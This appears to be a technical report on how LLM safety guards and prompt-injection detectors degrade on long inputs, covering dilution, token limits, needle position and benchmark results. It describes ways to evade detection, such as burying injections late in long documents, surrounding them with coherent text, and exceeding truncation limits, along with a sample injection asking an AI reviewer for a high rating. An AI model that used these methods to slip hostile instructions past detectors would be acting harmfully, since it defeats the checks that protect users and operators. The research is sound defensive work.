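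A classifier's maximum input length can be set below what its backbone supports. For *vektor-guard-v1*, a detector published by the newsletter The Inference Loop, the developer chose ModernBERT-large partly because its 8,192-token window would help find injections in long retrieved texts, but set the maximum length to 512 tokens. The newsletter's *vektor-guard-v2* raises the maximum to 2,048.

| Detector | Developer | Backbone | Fine-tuning limit (tokens) | Longest input supported or claimed (tokens) |
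|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGuard-1 | GuardionAI | mmBERT-base | – | 8,192 |
| Agent Guard V3.2 | dannyliv | ModernBERT-base | 1,024 | about 8,000 |
| vektor-guard-v2 | The Inference Loop | ModernBERT-large | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| vektor-guard-v1 | The Inference Loop | ModernBERT-large | 512 | 512 |
| Prompt Guard OSS Small | NeuralTrust | mmBERT-small | 512 | 512 |
| Opus Moderation 4 Neo | opus-research | ModernBERT-large | – | 512, rest cut off |

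A fine-tuning limit is only an upper bound on the training length. If a developer sets it to 2,048 tokens but the longest training prompt has 600, fine-tuning never covers position 601. About 93% of the examples for vektor-guard-v2 come from the same three public datasets used for the first version. Raising the limit only reduces truncation of any long examples already in those datasets, and the model card does not list the examples' lengths.

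To address this problem, Patronus Protect fine-tuned an mmBERT detector at 2,048 tokens and placed injections at random positions in long texts, according to its *Model Card for Wolf-Defender*. It also applied its modifications to harmless examples. Such training can teach a decision rule for long inputs, at least up to 2,048 tokens. But the card reports only overall results on mixed benchmarks, so the benefit at that length is unknown.

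The cards for the six detectors in the table don't list accuracy by input length either. Agent Guard's published scores come from 200 test prompts and 500 harmless instructions, and vektor-guard-v2's 99.5% accuracy comes from the developer's own test set. These results are evidence that the detectors work on inputs like those tested, but they don't show how the detectors perform at 8,192 tokens.

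A threshold can fail on new data even without a deliberate change in length. NeuralTrust set its threshold for a false positive rate of at most 1% on its validation data, but on five outside benchmarks that include harmless prompts, the rate ranged from 9.4% to 83.4%. The card does not report how much input length contributed, but a developer who moves from prompts to whole documents should expect to choose a new threshold.

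*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) independently tested nine detection methods on documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens, but none of the nine uses ModernBERT. To check a detector such as Agent Guard, a developer could place the same attacks in harmless texts of 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, and also run those texts without the attacks. If the detector misses more attacks as the texts get longer, the developer could then compare the attack's token vectors in short and long texts. Similar vectors would suggest that pooling is the cause, as in the Gemini probes, while large changes would suggest that the cause is the backbone or its fine-tuning.

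## Dilution of a harmful passage by the text around it

Dilution is the loss of signal from a harmful passage as the passage makes up a smaller share of the input. It caused the mean-pooled Gemini probe to miss almost every long attack. A generative guard computes its verdict at the last token of the input instead of averaging over tokens. Information about a harmful passage has to reach that token through attention, which can also dilute it.

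Adding harmless text around a harmful passage also makes the prompt longer and can put more distance between tokens, so the effects of dilution, length and position are easy to confuse. Constructed prompts can separate these effects. Suppose a harmful passage of 60 tokens stands at the very end of a prompt, just before the verdict. Adding 8,000 harmless tokens in front of it dilutes the passage but leaves its distance from the verdict unchanged. Adding 8,000 tokens of copies of the passage instead makes the prompt equally long without diluting the harmful content. Moving the passage from the end of the diluted prompt to the start changes its distance from the verdict but not its share of the text.

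### How softmax spreads attention over more tokens

Suppose one token has an attention score of 6 and every other token has a score of 0. The unnormalized weight of the first token is *e*⁶, or about 403, and each of the others has a weight of 1. Among 511 others, the token gets 403/(403 + 511), or 44% of the attention. Among 8,191 others it gets 4.7%, and among 32,767 only 1.2%. More generally, a passage of *k* tokens with a score advantage of *g* in a text of *N* tokens gets the share

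$$\frac{k\,e^{g}}{k\,e^{g}+N-k}$$

| Tokens in the text | Share of one token with an advantage of 6 | Share of a 60-token passage with an advantage of 6 | Advantage one token needs to get half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 44% | 98% | 6.2 |
| 8,192 | 4.7% | 75% | 9.0 |
| 32,768 | 1.2% | 43% | 10.4 |

The longer passage withstands dilution much better because at 512 tokens it has far more weight than it needs to dominate. Each doubling of the text raises the advantage a single token needs by about 0.7.

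A model could avoid dilution if its score advantages grew with the length of the text, but a trained model's scores are bounded. *SharpDraft* (2026), a paper on faster text generation, credits Veličković and colleagues with showing when softmax attention must disperse as the number of tokens grows. *DashAttention* (2026) states the result in terms of entropy, which measures how evenly the attention is spread. Entropy equals log *n* when all *n* tokens get equal weight, and the ratio of the attention's entropy to log *n* approaches 1 as the text grows without limit. This result does not show how much a particular guard loses at 8,000 tokens.

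*SharpDraft* also distinguishes the number of keys from the contrast between the highest-scoring keys and the rest. Harmless filler adds keys, while rotary angles that never occurred in training can reduce the contrast. Either change lowers the attention weight on the harmful passage.

The usual remedy, according to *AdaRoPE* (2026), is to multiply all scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length. If the factor is 1 at 512 tokens, it is 1.67 at 32,768. In the example, this raises the token's advantage from 6 to 10 and its share from 1.2% to 40%. *AdaRoPE* argues that one factor cannot suit every attention head.

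Outside safety, *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes to the same dispersion models' failures to find relevant documents among about a million tokens. But a guard can still catch a passage that has a small attention weight. The layer computes a weighted sum of value vectors, so a distinctive vector with a weight of 5% can still change the verdict if the filler's vectors contribute little in that direction. The effect of dispersion on a guard therefore has to be measured.

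### Thirteen guards on texts of up to 32,768 words

Chen and colleagues collected about 15,200 labeled prompts and answers from 17 safety benchmarks and placed each one, as a "needle", inside neutral text from English Wikipedia. To keep harmful material out of the filler, they ran several guards over the Wikipedia passages and discarded any that even one guard flagged. The inputs have eight lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words. The needle is at the start, the end, or one of three points in between.

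Each needle appears once among random passages and once among passages on a similar topic. This makes 30,400 inputs, of which 17,600 contain a harmful needle and 12,800 a harmless one. The table shows unsafe recall in per cent at five of the eight lengths, and the share of harmless inputs that each guard misclassified at the shortest and longest lengths.

| Guard | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | Harmless wrong, 256 | Harmless wrong, 32,768 |
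|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 | 18.9 | 20.1 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 | 32.8 | 22.2 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 88.4 | 78.5 | 63.3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 18.5 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 62.8 | 33.5 | 15.3 | 4.8 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 83.0 | 77.5 | 70.1 | 50.1 | 32.4 | 10.6 | 5.4 |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64.4 | 47.3 | 17.1 | 21.7 | 25.1 | 7.9 | 15.0 |
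| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, strict | 84.6 | 79.8 | 68.7 | 27.6 | 18.4 | 21.5 | 4.8 |
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 78.1 | 69.1 | 36.9 | 14.1 | 16.9 | 13.7 | 45.9 |
| NemotronReasoning-4B | 77.2 | 59.8 | 23.6 | 19.8 | 14.6 | 10.8 | 1.1 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 14.5 | 7.9 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, loose | 56.5 | 44.5 | 39.3 | 31.1 | 10.3 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, loose | 51.5 | 39.0 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 8.1 | 10.6 | 2.9 |
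| LlamaGuard4-12B | 55.5 | 25.1 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 16.3 | 43.1 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5 | 21.6 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| Average of the rows | 73.1 | 60.8 | 43.8 | 31.2 | 23.0 | 13.3 | 12.0 |

The 15 rows cover 13 guards because two Qwen3Guard models appear in both strict and loose mode. Average unsafe recall falls by 50.12 points between the shortest and longest texts, and more than half of that loss occurs by 4,096 words. Safe recall, the share of harmless inputs a guard correctly passes, hardly changes on average. Chen and colleagues report a change of −1.30 points, but the rows of their table average +1.30.

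The size of the drop varies widely between guards. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, OpenAI's guard, drops only from 83.73% to 68.91%. WildGuard starts slightly higher, at 86.36%, and ends at 0.09%, which is two of the 2,200 harmful inputs at that length. The average falls at every step, and Chen and colleagues describe the decline as monotonic, but NemotronGuardV2 reaches its lowest value at 4,096 words and then recovers by eight points. NemotronGuardV3 and LlamaGuard4 also rise slightly at the end.

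Most guards make fewer errors on harmless inputs as the text grows (safe recall rises with length in 11 of the 15 rows), and dilution can explain why. The harmless needles come from the same benchmarks as the harmful ones, and some of those benchmarks contain harmless prompts written to look dangerous. Filler weakens these false signals as well as the real ones, so the verdict moves toward "safe" whether the needle is harmful or harmless.

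Safe recall falls in the other four rows (WildGuard, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, and the second and third versions of NemotronGuard). At 32,768 words, between 6.5% and 39.7% of these guards' outputs did not follow the required format. Chen and colleagues counted every such output as an error, which means a miss if the needle was harmful and a false alarm if it was harmless.

This scoring rule matters for WildGuard, which produced 1,509 unreadable outputs for the 3,800 inputs of that length. It made 689 errors on harmless inputs, so at least 820 of the unreadable outputs came from harmful ones. An operator who blocked every input without a readable verdict would have stopped at least 37% of the harmful inputs rather than 0.09%, but would also have blocked many harmless ones.

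The Wikipedia filler contains little that could trigger a false alarm, because guards classified every passage as safe in advance. Ordinary long documents include medical advice and news reports of violence, so false positive rates in use could be higher than in this table.

### Repeating the needle instead of adding filler

To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, Chen and colleagues made a second set of 8,800 inputs with no harmless filler, repeating each harmful passage until it filled the whole text. The inputs range from 256 to 32,768 words. The averages cover the 13 guards, with Qwen3Guard in strict mode.

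| Rest of the text | Unsafe recall at 256 words | At 32,768 words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless filler | 76.04% | 25.10% | −50.94 |
| Copies of the needle | 85.41% | 67.50% | −17.91 |

Recall falls almost three times as far when the added text is harmless filler as when it is copies of the harmful passage. Chen and colleagues conclude that dilution is the main cause and attribute the remaining 17.91 points of the drop to length effects, such as context limits and unfamiliar positions.

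Repetition does more than remove the filler, though. A 100-word needle occurs about 328 times in a text of 32,768 words, which gives the guard many chances to detect it, and some copies lie directly before the verdict. A guard that could not use anything more than 500 tokens away would still do well on repeated needles but would miss a single needle at the start of a long document. The test therefore shows that guards can handle long texts full of harmful content, but it doesn't show whether they can detect one distant passage, so distance could account for some of the 33-point difference between the two declines.

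Chen and colleagues also sorted the inputs by the needle's share of the words. On prompts, recall fell from 73.7% when the needle made up at least half of the text to 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%. This adds little to the causal argument, because a needle of a given size makes up a smaller share only when the text is longer.

Results on many-shot jailbreaking suggest that length can reduce recall more than the tests with repeated needles indicate. In this attack, a long series of harmful example exchanges precedes the actual request, so most of the text is harmful. Average recall across six guards still fell from 93.3% at about 4,000 words to 39.4% at about 64,000. Part of the drop came from formatting failures, since 88.1% of YuFeng-XGuard's outputs on these prompts were unreadable. The longest prompts have about 58,000 words, or 77,000 tokens, which exceeds the maximum length of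 several guards.

Ronchetti found that detection was much worse on long prompts in which the harm was not confined to one passage. For the part of kNNGuard that compares a model's activations with stored examples, average AUC fell from 0.742 on prompts of up to 256 tokens to 0.554 on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens (0.5 is chance). Yet a separate text encoder could distinguish harmful from harmless prompts about equally well from the first, middle or last 256 tokens, with AUCs between 0.81 and 0.88.

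Replacing the short stored examples with longer ones raised the AUC on long prompts to 0.722, close to its level on short prompts. Most of the loss therefore came from comparing long prompts with short examples, because the activations at the last token shift as the text grows. The decision rule does not carry over to longer inputs, and adding harmless filler to a fixed harmful passage would not distinguish this problem from dilution.

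### Token limits as a rival explanation

Chen and colleagues measure length in words, but a model's input limit is in tokens. At the usual ratio, 4,096 words are about 5,500 tokens, 16,384 words are about 21,800, and 32,768 words are about 43,700. Some inputs therefore exceed the limits of the models that process them.

ShieldGemma is the clearest case, as it labeled every 16,384-word input safe. Those inputs are more than twice as long as the maximum sequence length in its fine-tuning, which Google's report *ShieldGemma* (2024) gives as "8k". *Gemma 2* (2024) reports that ShieldGemma's backbone has a context length of 8,192 tokens and that alternate layers attend only within a window of 4,096 tokens.

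Mistral (2024) specifies a limit of 32,000 tokens for Mistral 7B v0.3, WildGuard's backbone, so only the longest inputs exceed it. *RePolicy* (2026), a study of guards for AI agents, runs Llama Guard 4 with a maximum of 8,192 tokens and Qwen3Guard with 32,768. The next table shows how much of each guard's loss had already occurred at the longest length in the main results that fits within its limit.

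| Guard | Limit (tokens) | Longest length within the limit (words) | Unsafe recall at that length | Share of the total loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-9B | 8,192 | 4,096 | 6.7% | 84% |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 8,192 in *RePolicy* | 4,096 | 9.1% | 96% |
| WildGuard-7B | about 32,000 | 16,384 | 2.3% | 97% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 32,768 | 16,384 | 62.8% | 46% |

ShieldGemma and WildGuard had both lost most of their recall well within the token limit, so exceeding it cannot explain most of the decline in either guard. Exceeding the limit may explain why ShieldGemma's recall reached exactly zero and why many of WildGuard's outputs were unreadable.

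Qwen3Guard differs in that more than half of its lost recall came in the last step, from 16,384 to 32,768 words. YuFeng-XGuard has the same backbone, but Chen and colleagues mention that it uses YaRN with a factor of 4, which extends its limit to about 131,000 tokens. Its recall fell by 17.7 points in that step, compared with 29.4 for Qwen3Guard. The difference of about 12 points is consistent with Qwen3Guard losing recall because the input exceeded its limit, but the two guards also differ in their fine-tuning.

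Short fine-tuning texts are harder to rule out as an explanation, since ShieldGemma's 8,192-token cap is only an upper bound on their length. The ShieldGemma report describes mostly synthetic requests and answers, and the example it prints has 38 words. The sample training prompts in *WildGuard* (2024) are single sentences. Both guards could have learned a rule that works only on short texts, which would also make them fail when filler surrounds a harmful passage. Dilution and a short-text rule can both be true explanations, because training without filler does not teach a guard to ignore it.

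### Attention and the verdict inside the guards

Chen and colleagues looked for dilution directly in six of the guards. They measured the attention from the last input token to the needle, to the filler and to the rest of the prompt template, averaging the weights over all heads and layers.

As the text grew 128-fold, from 256 to 32,768 words, attention to the needle fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the guard, while attention to the filler rose. The drop was far smaller than it would have been if every token received equal weight. The softmax arithmetic predicts this for a passage of many tokens with a considerable score advantage. The 60-token passage in the earlier example loses only slightly more than half its share when the text grows 64-fold.

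When copies of the needle filled the text, attention to the needle rose with length. This was almost inevitable, because these texts contained no filler to take attention away from it. Chen and colleagues nevertheless take the result as confirmation that length alone does not draw attention away.

As attention to the needle weakened, the margin between the logits for "unsafe" and "safe" shrank on average in all six guards, and in several of them the "safe" logit became the larger one for many harmful inputs. Across 48 combinations of guard and length, attention to the needle correlated with the margin at 0.65 after controlling for length, and the margin correlated with recall at 0.83. Chen and colleagues call this consistent with a causal chain but not proof of one. The 48 points come from only six guards, and controlling for length does not remove other differences between those guards.

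Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence from an intervention. On harmful inputs of 8,192 to 32,768 words, they restricted the visible text to the harmful passage and the prompt template, and average recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they left an equal amount of random filler visible instead of the harmful passage, recall fell to 24.0%, so the gain did not come from shortening the visible text.

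The paper describes the method as attention masking, which normally leaves each token at its original position. If it did so here, the guards detected single needles at their original distances once the filler was masked. This result answers much of the objection to the repeated-needle test, because it involves only one copy of the needle.

The intervention probably used different samples or scoring from the main results, so its percentages are comparable only with each other. In the main results, the same six guards average 39.8% at 16,384 words and 28.8% at 32,768. To reach the intervention's average of 47.8% across 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 words, they would need about 75% at 8,192, but they average only 52.8% even at 4,096. The guards also flagged 24.0% of the inputs with the needle hidden. If no information about the needle leaked through other tokens, those flags were false alarms, and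 some of the detections in the full texts may be accidental too.

### Retrieval heads

A small share of the attention heads does much of the work of finding the needle. In each of the six guards, the 5% of heads with the most attention to the needle account for between 28% and 52% of all attention to it. To identify heads that prefer the needle regardless of its size, Chen and colleagues compare the attention per token:

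$$\sigma=\frac{A_{\text{needle}}/n_{\text{needle}}}{A_{\text{filler}}/n_{\text{filler}}}$$

Here *A* is the total attention to a part of the text and *n* is its number of tokens. If a 100-token needle gets 2% of a head's attention and 10,000 tokens of filler get 20%, σ is 10. A σ of 1 means that needle and filler tokens get the same attention on average. In the first softmax example, σ is 403 at every length, while the token's share falls from 44% to 1.2% as the text grows. Dilution can therefore reduce the attention the needle gets without reducing σ.

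Chen and colleagues ranked all heads by σ at each length and averaged the ranks. They call the top 5% "guard-specialized retrieval heads". Most of these are between 40% and 70% of the way through the layers.

On the same inputs, each guard and its backbone had similar rankings of heads by attention to the needle, with correlations of at least 0.74 at 32,768 words, but the guards' attention was more concentrated. In LlamaGuard3, the top 5% of heads gave the needle an average of 9.4% of their attention at that length, compared with 1.8% in its backbone.

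Fine-tuning therefore strengthened heads that the backbone already had, and the effect extended to long texts. This is some evidence that training on short texts does not damage a backbone's ability to attend to the needle in long ones.

To test whether these heads affect the verdict, Chen and colleagues multiplied the heads' attention to the needle by 2, 4 and 8 and rescaled the weights to sum to one. Recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. The same change to randomly chosen heads lowered recall by at most 0.3 points.

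Weaker attention from the retrieval heads to the needle is only part of how dilution changes the verdict. A factor of 8 is larger than the three- to fivefold loss of attention, yet it restored only 6.4 points, while hiding the filler restored more than 22. The intervention changed only the last token's attention in 5% of the heads, but filler can also affect the other heads and the vectors of every token that attends to it.

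### Needles in the middle of the text

The needle's position has a large effect on recall, and the effect grows with the length of the text. The next table compares average recall for needles at the two ends of the text and at the three points in between.

| Text being screened | Advantage of the ends at 256 words | At 16,384 words |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 6.7 points | 30.9 points |
| Model answers | 0.1 points | 17.9 points |

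A needle's share of the text cannot explain the effect of its position. In a 16,384-word text, a needle makes up the same share in the middle as at the end, so the softmax formula gives it the same weight in both places if its score advantage is the same. The guards must therefore give middle needles a smaller advantage or make less use of them. The position results fit the pattern described earlier, in which causal rotary models commonly attend most to the beginning of a text and to nearby tokens.

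Position does not fully explain the loss of recall. On prompts of 16,384 words, average recall was 55.5% for needles at the very end, close to the verdict. Needles that made up at least half of a prompt had a recall of 73.7%. The comparison is rough because the higher figure covers all positions, but it suggests that recall drops by nearly 20 points even when the needle is close to the verdict.

In answers of every length, guards detected a harmful passage best when it was at the start. They detected passages at the end no better than those in the middle. Chen and colleagues suggest that guards look for signs of harm mainly at the beginning of an answer but at both ends of a prompt.

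At 32,768 words, recall for needles at the end of a prompt fell to 31.3%. Token limits are a plausible cause, because software that truncates a long input usually removes its end. Truncation could also remove the instructions that follow the text and so produce unreadable outputs, but Chen and colleagues do not report whether their software truncated anything.

The effect of position also varies between guards. At 8,192 and 16,384 words, detection was 44 points higher at the ends of a text than in the middle for NemotronReasoning, and 38 points higher for both GuardReasoner and YuFeng-XGuard. NemotronReasoning and GuardReasoner write out their reasoning, but this evidently does not prevent them from overlooking the middle. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and PolyGuard depended much less on position. WildGuard and ShieldGemma missed nearly all harmful passages at these lengths, regardless of position.

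### Chat, code and Chinese text as filler

The topic of the filler has a smaller effect. Recall was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher when the Wikipedia passages were related to the needle than when they were random. Chen and colleagues explain this as priming, in which text on a risky topic keeps the guard sensitive to harmful content. Such text may also raise the harm score by itself, which would increase recall without helping the guard detect the needle.

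The test was repeated on six guards, using real chat conversations, source code and Chinese Wikipedia articles as filler, to check that the decline is not specific to Wikipedia.

| Filler | Unsafe recall at 256 words | At 2,048 words | At 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat conversations | 68.7% | 44.0% | 27.3% |
| Source code | 83.7% | 66.0% | 49.0% |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7% | 51.0% | 38.7% |

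Recall fell by 33 to 41 points, less than the 50 points that the same six guards lost with English Wikipedia as filler. For each percentage, the six guards classified the same 50 harmful needles, so small differences between the fillers mean little, but the drop itself is much too large to be chance. In all of these tests, the researchers inserted a needle into unrelated text, whereas an attacker can write a harmful passage to match the document around it.

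## Prompt injections buried in long documents

Suppose a researcher writes a 10,000-token paper and adds a 40-token sentence telling any AI reviewer to give it a high rating. This indirect prompt injection makes up 0.4% of the text, whereas it would make up 20% of a 200-token chat message.

### Why a document is harder to screen than a chat message

An attacker who writes a document chooses its length and where to put the injection. A chat user can also pad a message, but a 10,000-token message stands out. Papers are often that long, so operators can't treat a document's length as a warning sign. The extra text also makes the injection a smaller share of the whole.

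The protected model reads the whole document, but the classifier may not. A detector that cuts off its input at 512 tokens covers about 5% of a 10,000-token document. Injections placed late can also succeed more often, which gives attackers a reason to put them there. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, LongPIBench, with injections at the front, middle or end of long documents, and measured how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed them. The success rate was 53% at the front and 87% at the end in code review, 62% and 70% in email summaries, and 92% and 100% in paper reviews. Position made no difference only in résumés, where every injection succeeded.

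A prompt injection can be a single sentence that doesn't sound harmful, such as a request for a high rating, which mentions no violence or fraud. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) inserted instructions with harmless wording into ordinary documents and scored them with three detectors. A DeBERTa detector from ProtectAI assigned an average attack probability of 0.070, and the two sizes of Llama Prompt Guard 2 assigned 0.005 and 0.003.

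Harmless documents can also contain instructions, such as a manual that tells the reader to run a command or an email that asks for a reply by Friday. Whether such a sentence is an injection depends on who wrote it and what the user asked for, but most detectors receive only the text. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tests detectors on content that a system retrieves to answer a user's question. The first version of Prompt Guard caught 90% of the injections but also flagged 69% of the harmless content, which included documentation and how-to text. The paper attributes these false alarms to the detector not having the user's question. However, the ProtectAI detector also worked without the question, and it caught 88.8% of the injections while flagging only 7.0% of the harmless content. Detectors therefore differ in how often they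 mistake ordinary instructions for injections, but a longer document contains more of these instructions, which gives a detector more chances to raise a false alarm.

### Nine detectors on long documents

LongPIBench covers four tasks: reviewing a paper, screening a résumé, summarizing an email thread and reviewing a code change. For each task, Liu and colleagues generated 100 synthetic documents with GPT-5, building each one in steps to keep it coherent. They also used real documents, including emails from the Enron collection and 100 rejected submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference.

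The injections are written to produce outcomes an attacker might want, such as a high rating for the paper or approval of the code change. In the detector tests, each injection is written as if it came from someone in authority, such as the conference organizers. The table shows the results on the synthetic documents, first for paper review and then as a range across all four tasks.

| Detector | Clean papers flagged | Injected papers missed | Clean documents flagged, all tasks | Injections missed, all tasks |
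|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 43% | 3% | 23–43% | 0–21% |
| DataSentinel | 100% | 0% | 54–100% | 0–14% |
| DeBERTa detector | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| DistilBERT detector | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Embedding-vector detector | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Known-answer detection | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PIShield | 0% | 34% | 0% | 13–85% |
| Prompt Guard | 4% | 62% | 0–4% | 37–98% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 75% | 0% | 41–95% | 0–5% |

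Four of the nine detectors gave every synthetic document the same verdict, so they didn't distinguish injected documents from clean ones. The performance of the others varied widely by task. PIShield, which uses a language model's internal features, missed 13% of the injections in code review but 85% in email. It raised no false alarms, but each task had only 100 clean documents, so the true false-alarm rate for any one task could be as high as 3.7%.

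The sum of a detector's false positive and false negative rates gives a rough comparison, since a detector that always gives the same verdict totals 100 points. PIShield has the lowest total on papers (34) and code (13). Attention Tracker has the lowest on résumés (35) and email (64), though 64 is still poor.

Results were similar on the real documents. Prompt Guard 2 missed no injections but flagged between 46% and 100% of clean documents, depending on the task. PIShield again had no false alarms and missed 18% to 74% of injections. The first Prompt Guard missed every injection in the Enron emails.

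Length may cause false alarms as well as misses. Known-answer detection gives a language model the document along with an instruction to output a fixed value, and treats a missing value as a sign of injection. If a long document stops the model from following that instruction, the method flags the document whether or not it contains an injection. This could explain why it flagged everything here.

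### How much of this is due to length

The detector results have no short-text control, so they don't show how much of the error comes from length. A detector that learned to recognize commands to ignore earlier instructions might miss an appeal to authority even in a 100-word text. The ProtectAI detector caught 88.8% of injections in the retrieval test and none in LongPIBench, but the two tests differ in their attacks and documents as well as in length.

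Truncation is another possible cause. Liu and colleagues present splitting the text into segments as an alternative to processing it all at once, which suggests that the main results come from undivided documents. They do not say whether the software truncated those documents at each detector's input limit.

The attack results for injections at the end of a document are identical to the main attack results for the same model on all four tasks, so the benchmark probably places injections at the end by default. In that case, Prompt Guard 2 would have received the same text with and without the injection had it read only the first 512 tokens of each paper. But it flagged 75% of clean papers and 100% of injected ones, so it must have read further in at least some of them. The injection never changed the DeBERTa detector's classification, which is what truncation would produce.

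In an appendix, Liu and colleagues vary the length, but they measure how often the protected model follows the injection, not how often a detector catches it. They gave the model only a paper's abstract, the abstract with two other sections, or the full paper. The table shows the attack's success rate without a defense and with three defenses. SecInfer uses extra computation when the model answers. PromptLocate finds and removes the injected passage after DataSentinel has flagged the text. MetaSecAlign 8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned to resist injections.

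| Text given to the model | No defense | SecInfer | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 91% | 45% | 78% |

PromptLocate and MetaSecAlign work well on an abstract and much worse on a full paper. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the test covers only paper review, but its full-paper figures equal the averages over all four tasks in the main results. The main results for paper review alone are 56% for PromptLocate and 100% for MetaSecAlign, so the effect of length may be larger than the table shows.

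DataSentinel flagged every injected paper in the main results, so PromptLocate's failures on full papers probably come from the step that finds and removes the injected passage. DataSentinel caught all the injected papers only because it flags every clean paper too.

SecInfer fails on the abstract almost as often as on the full paper, yet Liu and colleagues report attack success rates of only 0% to 1% against it on three older benchmarks with short texts. Something other than length, such as the type of attack or the task, must explain that difference. For the defenses that do get worse on longer text, Liu and colleagues suggest that dilution and position effects may be the causes, but say their test cannot separate the two.

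### How ordinary text hides an injection

In a small experiment, Biswas surrounded the same harmlessly worded instructions with up to 600 characters of either a coherent document or neutral padding, keeping the length the same for both. The ProtectAI detector gave the instructions alone an average attack probability of 0.523. That score rose to 0.600 with 600 characters of padding and fell to 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text.

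The instruction makes up the same share of the text with padding as with coherent text, so its share cannot explain the difference in scores. The inputs are far shorter than 512 tokens, so truncation cannot explain it either. The padding may keep the score high because it looks suspicious by itself, but this would not explain why coherent text lowered the score. Prompt Guard 2 gave scores near zero with either kind of filler because it did not detect the instructions even without filler.

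Developers who test a detector by surrounding injections with meaningless filler could overestimate how safe it would be on real documents. A detector can also fail on a document of a few hundred words for reasons that a longer context window would not fix.

Detectors can also raise more false alarms on documents than on prompts. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then kept that threshold for harmless emails and tables. The ProtectAI detector flagged 39.7% of these, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model flagged 14.5%, and the smaller one flagged 2.7%. When the documents contained injections that change the form of the model's answer, such as its language, the three detectors missed 69%, 69% and 97% of them, respectively. Biswas appended these injections at the end and truncated inputs at 512 tokens, so any longer input would have lost part or all of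 its injection.

In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) trained a small detector called DeFuse to find injections that stay inactive until a later event. It ranked texts almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9994, but they report that it still needs a threshold that accounts for text length.

### The same questions in short and long contexts

The most direct comparison of short and long texts comes from Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*. They started with 900 question-answering examples from an existing injection benchmark, each with a short passage that contains the answer. A language model expanded the text before and after the sentence containing the answer, without giving the answer away. This worked for 694 examples, whose new contexts average 4,032 words, or about 4,900 tokens. Each of these questions therefore has a short and a long context with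 the same answer.

Phan and colleagues ran five types of attack on three models and compared eight defenses:

- Reminder tells the model, before the text, not to follow instructions in it.
- The instructional defense warns the model about malicious content.
- Spotlight marks the text with delimiters.
- Sandwich repeats the user's task after the text.
- RAGDefender groups passages by similarity and removes suspicious ones.
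- MELON runs the model again without the user's task and flags an injection if the model behaves the same way.
- INDIRECT-PIA is a trained detector that finds and removes injected instructions.
- MINE, their own method, keeps only the passages that are most relevant to the question and consistent with one another.

The table shows the average attack success rate in per cent, first for short contexts and then long ones. The last column shows the share of questions Llama-3.1-70B answered correctly under attack.

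| Defense | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Correct answers, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 → 87.4 | 70.5 → 75.5 | 76.5 → 73.5 | 39.4 → 29.9 |
| Reminder | 89.8 → 85.5 | 43.1 → 81.4 | 70.5 → 71.4 | 55.7 → 20.4 |
| Instructional | 85.9 → 87.5 | 51.1 → 80.4 | 64.7 → 59.2 | 55.4 → 27.6 |
| Spotlight | 74.4 → 61.8 | 56.6 → 58.0 | 61.2 → 52.2 | 45.2 → 41.2 |
| Sandwich | 61.6 → 52.2 | 29.4 → 25.5 | 32.6 → 27.7 | 68.2 → 69.9 |
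| RAGDefender | 83.1 → 87.0 | 52.3 → 81.0 | 68.7 → 66.1 | 37.4 → 23.4 |
| MELON | 45.7 → 21.1 | 14.2 → 11.5 | 15.7 → 12.1 | 30.2 → 22.7 |
| INDIRECT-PIA | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 69.0 → 72.1 |
| MINE | 0.5 → 1.6 | 0.6 → 0.4 | 0.5 → 0.7 | 91.9 → 89.3 |

Longer contexts did not make attacks more successful in general. Across the 27 pairs of success rates in the table, the rate rises in 11, falls in 13 and stays at zero in 3. The only increases of more than ten points are for Reminder, the instructional defense and RAGDefender on Llama-3.1-70B.

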